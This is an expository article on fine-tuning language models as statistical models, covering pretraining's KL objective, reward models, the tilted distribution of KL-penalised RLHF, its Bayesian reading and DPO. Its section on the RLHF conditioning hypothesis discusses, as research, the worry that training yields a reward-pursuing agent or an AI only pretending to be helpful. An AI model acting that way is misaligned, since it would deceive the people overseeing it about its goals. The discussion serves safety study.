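# Fine-tuning as a statistical model, and how preference training changes what language models do

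## What is a statistical model, and what do pretraining and fine-tuning do to one?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they fit a large neural network to an enormous amount of text, so that it gives a probability to each possible next word after any passage. In fine-tuning, they train the resulting network, called a base model, on a much smaller amount of chosen material until it answers questions and follows instructions.

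Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a fine-tuned one on a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then an executive order and some fragments about the calendar, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model's probabilities can be read fairly clearly as estimates of how text of this kind continues. Researchers disagree about whether the fine-tuned model's probabilities estimate anything, and if so what.

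### A family of distributions and a population

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, and a statistician fits one of them to data from some population. Kempthorne (2016), in *Statistical Models*, defines it as a family of distributions for the observed data. *Statistical models*, a chapter of University of Bath lecture notes, says that a statistician makes a model by ruling out many of the possible distributions.

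Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails, and describing an unrestricted probability distribution over them takes 1,023 numbers. If we assume that the tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads, we need only one number, that chance, which is the model's parameter. Fitting the model means choosing the parameter's value from the data. The usual method, maximum likelihood, is to choose the value that makes the observed data most probable, so seven heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 0.7.

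That estimate is useful because it applies beyond the ten tosses. *What is a statistical model?* (McCullagh, 2002) argues that inference from a model is impossible unless the model extends naturally to the domain of interest; for prediction, that domain has to include future cases. *Models and Statistical Inference* (Lenhard, 2006), a history of a dispute between the founders of modern statistics, heads its discussion of models with the question "of what population is this a random sample?"

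### Pretraining as estimation

Pretraining fits this description well. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand items. It gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

Q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

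If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "rained" 0.02 after "It", and the end of the text 0.25 after "It rained", then the complete text "It rained" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0005.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, distinguishes three distributions that other accounts often conflate. P is the unknown distribution of text in the population. The empirical distribution records only the texts in the training corpus. Q is a member of the parametric family, which contains one distribution for each setting of the network's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. The empirical distribution is known, but it is useless as a model of language because it gives probability zero to every text outside the corpus. The network avoids this problem by representing similar contexts in similar ways, so training on one context also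 affects its predictions in similar contexts that the corpus doesn't contain.

Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log Q(x) over texts x. A model does well on this measure when it gives high probability to the texts that actually turn up. Its link to the population runs through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

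KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all texts. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

cross-entropy of Q under P = KL(P‖Q) + H(P)

where H(P), the entropy of P, measures the unpredictability of the text itself. No choice of weights alters H(P). Whatever weights minimise the cross-entropy therefore also minimise the divergence from the text distribution to the model, a result that *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a formal proposition. Aboulalaâ derives the same identity with the corpus in place of P, and there minimising the divergence is exactly maximum likelihood. The choice of loss matters too. Logarithmic loss is strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Aboulalaâ notes that, up to rescaling, it is the only such loss that depends on nothing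 but the probability given to what actually happened.

Language models fit the textbook picture imperfectly. P almost never belongs to the family, which statisticians call misspecification, so with more data the estimate approaches the member of the family closest to P in KL divergence, not P itself. The standard theory also treats training texts as independent draws, but developers cut one long stream of documents into blocks of fixed length, so two blocks may come from the same article. The population is also limited to text that survived filtering. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, estimates that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they train on. A high probability from a base model therefore means that a passage is typical of the filtered text, not that it is true.

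### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. Let P give each of them 50%, and let Q give yes 90% and no 10%. With natural logarithms,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

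If Q goes to 100% yes, KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite, because half of the draws from P are answers that have zero probability under Q. KL(Q‖P) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69.

Pretraining minimises the KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the text and Q is the model's distribution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this quantity as the extra loss from assuming that the world follows Q when it follows P. The loss is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write, but small if it spreads a little probability over strings nobody writes. Aboulalaâ connects this small penalty with language models' tendency to produce fluent falsehoods.

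Preference training uses the version that puts the trained model first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) says that minimising this version encourages a model to concentrate its probability on one of the target's likely answers and ignore the others. This happens when the model can't match the target exactly. A family of models flexible enough to contain the target can bring both versions to zero.

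### From example answers to preferences

Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with answers worth copying and continue training the model on the tokens of those answers. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and the answer is a finished poem. The loss is still the cross-entropy, so this stage is still maximum likelihood, and only the population the text is drawn from has changed. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the distribution of these answers need not match that of the pretraining text, since the people who built the dataset included only helpful responses.

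Preference data records which of two answers a labeller prefers, so nobody has to supply an ideal answer. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". One answer is about the culmination of the Apollo program, and the other is about people who build a special rocket, walk around on the moon and come home safely. If a labeller picks the second answer, that choice is one data point. The labellers were originally human, but Lambert says much of this feedback now comes from AI models.

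The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Each answer y to a prompt has a number r(y), its reward, and the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is the logistic function of the difference:

chance of preferring y₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If the rocket answer has reward 2 and the Apollo answer reward 1, the formula gives the rocket answer a 73% chance of winning. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure before proposing an alternative. In the standard procedure, a separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict rewards by maximum likelihood on the recorded choices. The reward model is a statistical model in the full textbook sense, with a family of distributions, data and a population, but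 the members of its population are labellers' judgements about pairs of answers, not texts.

The final stage returns to the language model. Its developers now treat it as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions; with only the two moon-landing answers available, a policy is just a pair of probabilities, say 50% each. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, serves as the reference model. The training program samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to raise

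average reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, consists of fitting the reward model and training against it. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for departing from the reference. Suppose the reference gives each moon-landing answer 50%, and the rewards are 1 for the rocket and 0 for Apollo. A move to 90% rocket raises the average reward by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.37 · β, by the calculation above. The move gains 0.36 overall at β = 0.1 but loses 0.34 at β = 2, where the policy does better to stay at the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety that pure reward-seeking would destroy. The policy that maximises the whole expression is the reference probabilities reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

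Developers vary this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, using a classification loss and no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Preference datasets have also grown. Lambert gives rough figures of 100,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and a million for Tülu 3 in 2024.

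### Three claims about the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is a procedure and a statistical model is an object, so the question of whether fine-tuning is a statistical model has no answer as worded. Someone who asks it may mean any of three claims, which need separate names because one can be true while another is false.

The distribution claim, that the fine-tuned network still defines a probability distribution over text, is true by construction. For each position, the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates those numbers and divides the results by their sum, so the outputs are positive and sum to one whatever the weights are. The only technical worry is that a model might never stop generating, in which case some probability would go to infinite strings. Aboulalaâ cites a proof that the usual families of models avoid this, and a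 proof about a whole family should cover its fine-tuned members too.

The estimation claim is that fine-tuning is a statistical estimator, a rule that takes in data and returns a value for a definite unknown quantity. Supervised fine-tuning and fitting a reward model both qualify. It is less clear whether the reinforcement learning stage does. Wagner and Abend stress that a reward belongs to a single output and not to a distribution, so without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Whether the penalty turns this optimisation into an estimate of some quantity is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the method.

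The population claim is the most demanding. Under this claim, the fine-tuned model's probabilities still describe a population of text, so if the model assigns an answer a probability of 30%, about 30% of the answers in that population match it. One has to specify the population independently of the model. Otherwise the claim would be true of every model, since any distribution describes samples from itself.

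Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that researchers can treat large language models as statistical models because they depend heavily on data and generate text by random sampling. Both reasons apply as much to fine-tuned models as to base models, and they make a good case for studying either kind with statistical tools. But they don't establish which population, if any, a fine-tuned model's probabilities describe.

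A language model can define a probability distribution over text without that distribution describing the text people write. An untrained network with random weights uses the same softmax, so its probabilities also add up to one, but it would produce gibberish that nobody has ever written. Only the training objective and the data can connect these probabilities to anything outside the network.

In a position paper, Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how changing the objective can break that connection. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model of honest reports about the coin should give "heads" a probability of 0.7. A model whose reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one should answer "heads" every time, which makes it right 70% of the time. If it guessed heads only 70% of the time, it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Giving "heads" a probability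 of 1 is therefore correct for its task, but it is a bad estimate of how often the coin lands heads and of how often people report heads.

However, the example does not refute the population claim outright, because a sharply concentrated answer may describe a different population, such as the guesses of competent forecasters. Wagner and Abend add that ordinary language modelling would also lead to a probability near 1 if the training text consisted of predictions by people trying to be right. Testing the claim therefore requires first specifying the population.

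The estimation claim doesn't settle the matter either. The 73% in the moon-landing example may be an excellent estimate of how often labellers prefer the rocket answer, but it doesn't measure how often people write such an answer. Developers also want the model to describe the pretraining text inaccurately in places. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have learned about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

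## When does preference training amount to updating the base model on evidence?

Shanahan (2022) defends a version of the population claim in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He holds that a language model after RLHF is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed".

Shanahan's example is an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. Shanahan thinks the person who types those words is really asking which words are most likely to come next in the public corpus of human text. Raters instructed to favour political neutrality then push the model towards something like "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, this changes the question only a little, so that the person is now asking which words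 are most likely to come next among those that users and raters would approve of.

Shanahan supports this by suggesting that a model after RLHF is equivalent to one pretrained in the ordinary way on a larger corpus, to which raters and users had added enough texts of their own to outweigh the ones they dislike. He also argues that RLHF could build a language model from nothing, given an enormous number of raters and an extremely long time. The raters would see random tokens at first and would favour the occasional "he said" or "the cat", then longer phrases, then sentences, until the model matched a conventionally pretrained one. He concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it.

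As it stands, the equivalence is too easy to satisfy, because somebody could in principle write a corpus with any distribution over text, even that of an untrained network. The claim is informative only if we can work out, before looking at the trained model, which texts the raters would have to add. The mathematics of the RLHF objective makes that possible.

### Maximising reward alone

Suppose the starting model gives the compliment and the insult 45% probability each and the neutral answer, "a well-known politician", 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 0 and 3. The average reward is 0.3. Moving probability to the neutral answer always raises the average, so if reward is the whole objective, the optimal model gives that answer 100% probability, for an average of 3. For any set of answers with a single best member, the optimum is likewise a point mass, a distribution with all its probability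 on one answer, because an average equals its largest term only when all the weight is on that term.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They argue that the objective itself is at fault, because collapse would follow even if the training program explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view, nobody wants a language model that can produce only one text, however good. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which reward maximisation made samples less fluent or less varied. They grant that someone who wants a translation may care only about the single best output, but they argue that a full distribution is still useful there, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because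 the single most probable output is often poor.

Some alignment researchers don't accept that collapse is a flaw. They argue that the best action is rarely a random one, so a model should settle on the output that looks best, and developers who want ten different answers should reward the differences directly. They value the KL penalty for practical reasons, such as keeping the model exploring and the reward model accurate. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because a point mass on one output is fine for making decisions but is a terrible model of how people write.

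### The tilted distribution

Now add the penalty. Write a(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, q(y) for the policy's probability and r(y) for the reward. RLHF tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · KL(q‖a)

To find the best q, multiply every reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

p(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

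This p is the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · [log p(y) − log a(y) + log Z]

Putting that into J, and writing out the KL divergence as a sum, gives

J(q) = β · Σ q(y) · [log p(y) − log a(y) + log Z − log q(y) + log a(y)]

The two log a(y) terms cancel. Since log Z is the same for every answer and the q(y) sum to one, log Z comes out of the sum. What remains inside is the negative of KL(q‖p), so

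J(q) = β · [log Z − KL(q‖p)]

Dymetman (2026) sets out this identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that the tilted distribution p is the one best policy, because the policy q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. If the network can't represent p exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q‖p). Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as imitating a particular target distribution, although nobody writes that target down during training.

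In the Frump example with β = 1, the weights are 0.45 for the compliment, 0.45 for the insult and 0.1 · e³ ≈ 2.01 for the neutral answer. Their total, Z, is 2.91, so the target probabilities are about 15% each for the compliment and the insult and 69% for the neutral answer. With β = 0.5, the neutral answer's probability is 98%. In the moon-landing example with β = 2, the penalty for raising the rocket answer to 90% exceeded the gain in reward, and the optimum raises it only to 62%.

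When the lowest reward is 0, the tilted distribution is exactly a mixture of the original text and the texts Shanahan's raters would have to add. Each text y appears among the additions in proportion to a(y) · (exp(r(y)/β) − 1), and there are Z − 1 additions for every original text. In the Frump example, that is about two neutral sentences per original continuation at β = 1 and about forty at β = 0.5. "Slightly skewed" is therefore a fair description only when β is large.

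The supplement must also match the reference model's proportions among texts with equal rewards, which it would not do if raters wrote it in their own words. Shanahan's picture would be more accurate if the raters sifted through a huge number of samples from the model and added copies of the ones they liked to the corpus.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule revises the probability of each hypothesis after an observation by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescaling to give the posterior. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF with a KL penalty is a way of doing Bayesian inference, rather than something that only resembles it.

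Their derivation uses a hypothetical test that a text y passes with probability exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or below. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, passing the test means being inoffensive. For example, suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive. If someone draws one of the two from the model and learns only that it was inoffensive, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% that it was the safer answer. The tilted distribution at β = 1 gives the safer answer the same probability.

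A posterior over all possible texts is usually too complicated for a network to represent exactly. Statisticians often handle such cases by variational inference, which means choosing, from a family of distributions they can work with, the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. At β = 1 the identity above becomes

J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖p)

Here Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference model passes the test. J can never exceed log Z, and it approaches log Z as q approaches the posterior. In the two-answer example, Z is 0.6 and log Z is −0.51. A policy that stays at 50% each scores −0.65, while the posterior, at 75% and 25%, scores −0.51. Training that raises J therefore performs variational inference.

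Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this reading is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Developers often define the target by exponentiating a reward, but those who only want to ban curse words could instead give zero probability to every text that contains one and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Training with a KL penalty approximates the target. Developers can also approximate it without training by sampling from the original model and resampling until the text contains no curse words. If a model performs badly, the target may have been badly chosen or the model may approximate a good target poorly, and these problems need different fixes.

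Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term. Generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results. They infer that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. This is good evidence that the KL term matters, but the comparison is between objectives and doesn't show how close a trained network gets to the target under either one.

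The reference model in RLHF, which serves as the prior, has normally been through supervised fine-tuning, so it is no longer the base model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, handles this by treating training as a sequence of updates in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. This works because tilting a distribution by one reward and then by another gives the same result as tilting it once by the sum of the two scaled rewards. However, RLHF counts as an update of the base model only if supervised fine-tuning also counts as an update on evidence.

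### Five answers and a checker

Dymetman studies the simplest kind of reward, the kind RLVR often uses, in which a program gives 1 to a valid answer and 0 to an invalid one. His small example has five possible answers with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are valid, so the base model gives a valid answer half the time. (Here the base model is also the reference.)

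For a valid answer the factor exp(r/β) is exp(1/β), and for an invalid one it is 1. If A is the base model's share of valid answers, the tilted distribution's share is

validity = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

| | Answer 1 (valid) | Answer 2 (valid) | Answer 3 (valid) | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
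| β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Answer 2 is 2.2 times as probable as answer 1 in every row, because training multiplies the probability of every valid answer by the same factor and so preserves the ratios among them. Only the odds of a valid answer against an invalid one change, rising from 1:1 in the base model to 2.7:1, 7.4:1 and 148:1 as β falls.

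The bottom row is the base model conditioned on validity. Anyone could sample from it by drawing answers from the base model and throwing away the invalid ones. Dymetman shows that of all the distributions that give only valid answers, this one is closest to the base model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖conditioned base model) + log(1/A)

The second term is fixed (log 2 ≈ 0.69 in this example), so the sum is smallest when q is the conditioned base model.

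Reward alone can't pick out this distribution, because a policy that always gives answer 2 has an average reward of 1, and so does every mixture of the three valid answers. So maximising a binary reward allows collapse but doesn't require it. Among these policies, the penalty favours the conditioned base model. At β = 0.2 it scores 0.861, just under the optimum of 0.863, while the policy that always gives answer 2 scores 0.697.

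The penalty breaks ties among valid answers for any β above zero, however small. In theory, as β approaches zero, the result approaches the conditioned base model. When β is zero, the objective scores all valid answers equally, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

### Is a reward evidence?

A likelihood is the probability of some observation. The inoffensiveness example has a clear event to observe, but an ordinary reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and no one observes an answer "passing". Part of this difference is harmless. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions or the tilted distribution, where dividing by Z cancels the extra factor. So if rewards have an upper limit, they can be shifted to meet the requirement that they be negative.

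It is harder to say what the evidence would be. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other, so perhaps the evidence is a labeller's approval. But labellers often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which labellers agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and two in which they agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the idea of a ground truth for the reward model is problematic. Updating on the approval of a particular pool of labellers is still coherent, but it is narrower than updating on human preferences.

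In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence depends on how the observation came about, and exaggerating it is a mistake. In RLHF, the developer chooses that strength by setting β. At β = 0.5, the chances of 0.9 and 0.3 from the earlier example are squared to 0.81 and 0.09, and the probability of the safer answer rises from 75% to 90%. That would be the right posterior if two independent raters had both found the answer inoffensive. At β = 0.1 it would take ten such raters, so using that setting with only one judgement counts it ten times.

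Dymetman points out that β is also hard to interpret. Suppose developers want 90% of answers to be valid. They need β ≈ 0.23 if 10% of the base model's answers are valid, and β ≈ 0.45 if half are. If 90% are already valid, they need no tilt. The same β therefore produces different validity rates with different base models. Dymetman would rather have developers specify the validity rate they want and calculate β from it.

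Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such choices. They also say it doesn't yet explain why, in others' RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Tilting offers a partial explanation. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by exactly σ · √(2 · KL). But this formula describes the optimum for each value of β, whereas the experiments tracked models during training, which need not follow the same formula.

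The tilted distribution is still the optimum, whatever its terms are called. But the word "evidence" suggests that something justifies the size of the update, and in most RLHF that size depends on a setting the developer chooses.

### When training misses the target

The identity describes the optimal policy, but a real training run ends at a different one, and some recipes don't have that optimum as their target. Dymetman notes that recent work on RLVR has argued for dropping the KL penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to its starting point because training was short or each step was small, but the optimum of its training objective is not a tilted distribution.

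Even with the KL penalty, training that misses the optimum can end far from the conditioned base model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in his five-answer example. The first is 93% valid and keeps the valid answers in the base model's proportions. The second is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on answer 3. The first is far closer to the conditioned base model, measured by how much probability would have to move to make the two match. But when β is below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective, because its extra five percentage points of validity outweigh its larger KL penalty.

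In a second toy experiment, which examined training itself, Dymetman took all 27 three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary and counted a sequence as valid if its first and last tokens matched. The base model produced valid sequences about 35% of the time. He then trained a policy by gradient ascent, using exact calculations instead of random samples. Even when the policy was flexible enough to represent the target perfectly, training from the base model with a small β led it to produce a single sequence almost every time, because the steep early gain in validity moved it toward that sequence before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

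In that experiment the objective had the right optimum and the policy could express it, so the failure came from the training dynamics. (When a policy can't express the target, a small β creates an additional pressure towards collapse.) The model had only 27 possible outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this failure occurs in large language models. It does show that a trained model may not be a Bayesian posterior even when the optimum of its objective is one.

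### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Korbak's thesis separates two claims. The first is that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", because the distribution that maximises its objective is a posterior. The second, stronger claim is that models trained with RLHF in practice are best seen as conditional models. This is called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a name that comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023).

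Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what would appear in its data, given some model of the world that produced the data. A prompt conditions the prediction on particular words having appeared. They hypothesize that RLHF conditions it less directly, on the text having some property that earns reward, and call this hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". They care whether it is true because it affects safety. If the trained model is still a predictor, developers can ask which condition it is predicting under and try to pick a safe one, but choosing a better condition gives no assurance if training has produced an agent that pursues reward or some other goal.

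They describe two ways it could fail, depending on how much the course of training shapes the result. Suppose it matters a lot. A good predictor of human text needs some machinery for predicting how people pursue goals. RLHF on helpfulness might at first make the model predict a very helpful agent. But training no longer tests the model on everything else it used to predict, so gradient descent could strip away the rest and use the goal-pursuing machinery directly to choose outputs.

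Suppose instead that training finds the simplest network that scores well, regardless of the path it takes. After RLHF, the network has to store in its weights the condition that a prompt would otherwise supply. A condition such as "text from the right sort of helpful assistant" may be complicated. An agent that has a simple goal, and works out during training what will earn reward and produces it, could be simpler to encode. Hubinger and colleagues think RLHF is more likely to amount to conditioning the base model when the path of training matters, because training then starts from a model they believe is a predictor. They suggest mixing pretraining data into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, to keep the model capable of general prediction.

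Neither route comes with a measurement. They are arguments about what gradient descent might do, and Hubinger and colleagues present them as such.

If Korbak's limiting result held in practice, a KL penalty would be one way to make the hypothesis hold. Hubinger and colleagues describe β as the size of the update. A strong penalty gives a modest update, and no penalty gives an infinite one, as if the observation were absolute truth. By Dymetman's analysis, the last point needs correcting. The infinite update is the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, but training with no penalty at all doesn't necessarily produce it. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that developers can often do without an explicit penalty if they stop training once the KL divergence reaches some threshold, and they cite experiments in which the penalty didn't improve true reward at a given divergence. They don't claim that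 the formal result covers this case.

Even if RLHF produces a conditional model, it may be hard to tell what the model is conditioned on. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the picture corresponds to the condition that the picture contains a cat. A reward for images that people find beautiful could lead to a model of a more beautiful world, of one rater's tastes, or of somebody eager to please that rater. Likewise, "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could both explain high scores for helpfulness. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The reward would then be a log probability, as Korbak and colleagues' derivation assumes. Keeping rewards bounded would also limit how far the update can move the model.

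Some critics in online AI safety forums reject the hypothesis because they think RLHF turns a predictor into an agent that steers text towards rewarding outcomes. They know the Bayesian result and grant that one could describe such a model as having updated its beliefs about the world far too strongly, but they find it more useful to call it an agent. They mainly regret losing calibrated conditional prediction, which they consider the most valuable thing about a base model.

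Others call the result a biased predictor. In their view, the numbers a fine-tuned model assigns to continuations measure how good they are by some opaque standard rather than how probable they are, and this bias could in principle encode goals. These critics prefer methods that keep the pretraining loss and supply the condition as an input, for example by marking good text with a special label during training and including that label in the prompt later. A sceptical reply is that, with either method, developers know exactly which loss they used but not what the network computes internally. Predicting human demonstrators isn't obviously less safe than predicting internet text.

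People who describe a preference-trained model as an "agent" and people who describe it as a "conditional predictor" can agree on its probabilities for any given set of prompts. They then differ in what they expect on other prompts. The hypothesis that preference training amounts to updating the base model on evidence is easier to test when it is tied to a formula.

### What each view predicts

Start with ratios. If a trained model has reached its tilted distribution, then for any two answers to the same prompt

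log( q(y₁)/q(y₂) ) − log( a(y₁)/a(y₂) ) = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

with the same β throughout. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Anyone with access to the reference model, the reward model and the trained model can check this. The check has to use the reward model's actual scores, since a difference too small for a person to notice can matter a great deal: at β = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 7.4. The critics' view implies no such rule. An agent that has settled on one valid solution has no reason to preserve the proportions of the others, and a predictor with an arbitrary bias would shift equally rewarded answers by different amounts.

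Exact Bayesian conditioning can make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a reference model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and on questions like this each answer is right that often. Conditioning the model's random draws on being right raises A to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, A gets 99%. Korbak himself notes that nothing in the reinforcement learning objective explicitly encourages uncertainty estimates that track a model's rate of error. Under exact conditioning, dividing each probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling would recover the original 60%. If the critics are right that training turns the predictor into something else, that calculation should fail.

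Conditioning the base model can reduce the variety of its answers. In Dymetman's five-answer example, the base model has as much variety as 4.8 equally likely answers, measured by the exponential of its entropy. The conditioned base model has 2.9, and a policy that always gives the same answer has 1. The loss from conditioning comes entirely from removing invalid answers. Hubinger and colleagues report that models often lose much more variety after reinforcement learning, getting stuck on one successful kind of response, and they count this as a departure from Korbak's limit. They attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence in preference training, which is the reverse of pretraining's. But low variety alone doesn't show a departure from the limit, because with finely graded rewards and a small β, the exact tilted distribution may itself put nearly all its probability on a few answers.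 The trained model's variety therefore has to be compared with that of the exact tilted distribution.

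## What does direct preference optimisation estimate?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same tilted distribution as RLHF, but in a single stage. The formula for that distribution gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Developers can then fit that reward to labellers' choices by adjusting the policy.

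DPO estimates how often labellers prefer one answer to another. The policy's probabilities for text follow from that estimate, the reference model and β, which the developer chooses.

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation has four steps. It starts from the tilted distribution for a single prompt:

p(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here a(y) is again the reference model's probability of answer y. The formula is hard to use directly because the rescaling constant Z is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

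The second step solves the formula for the reward, as before:

r(y) = β · log( p(y)/a(y) ) + β · log Z

The third step puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ = σ( β · log( p(y₁)/a(y₁) ) − β · log( p(y₂)/a(y₂) ) )

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant also cancels when labellers rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

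Nobody knows p, so the fourth step replaces it with q, the policy in training, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the labeller actually made. If the labeller preferred y₁, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log( q(y₁)/a(y₁) ) − β · log( q(y₂)/a(y₂) ) )

The quantity β · log( q(y)/a(y) ) is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.

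For each pair, the training program computes four log probabilities, one for each answer under each model, without having to generate any answers. The usual alternative in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy generates new answers throughout training and each update can change the policy only by a limited amount. PPO needs a reward model and, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, a critic, which is an extra network that estimates expected rewards. PPO therefore keeps four networks in memory, while DPO keeps two.

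### A model of choices

Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, just as fitting a reward model is. The family of distributions describes which of two answers a labeller picks, and the language model's log ratios serve as its parameters. The data are therefore the labellers' choices, even though the network being trained still produces text. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone would instead fit the language model to the text of those answers.

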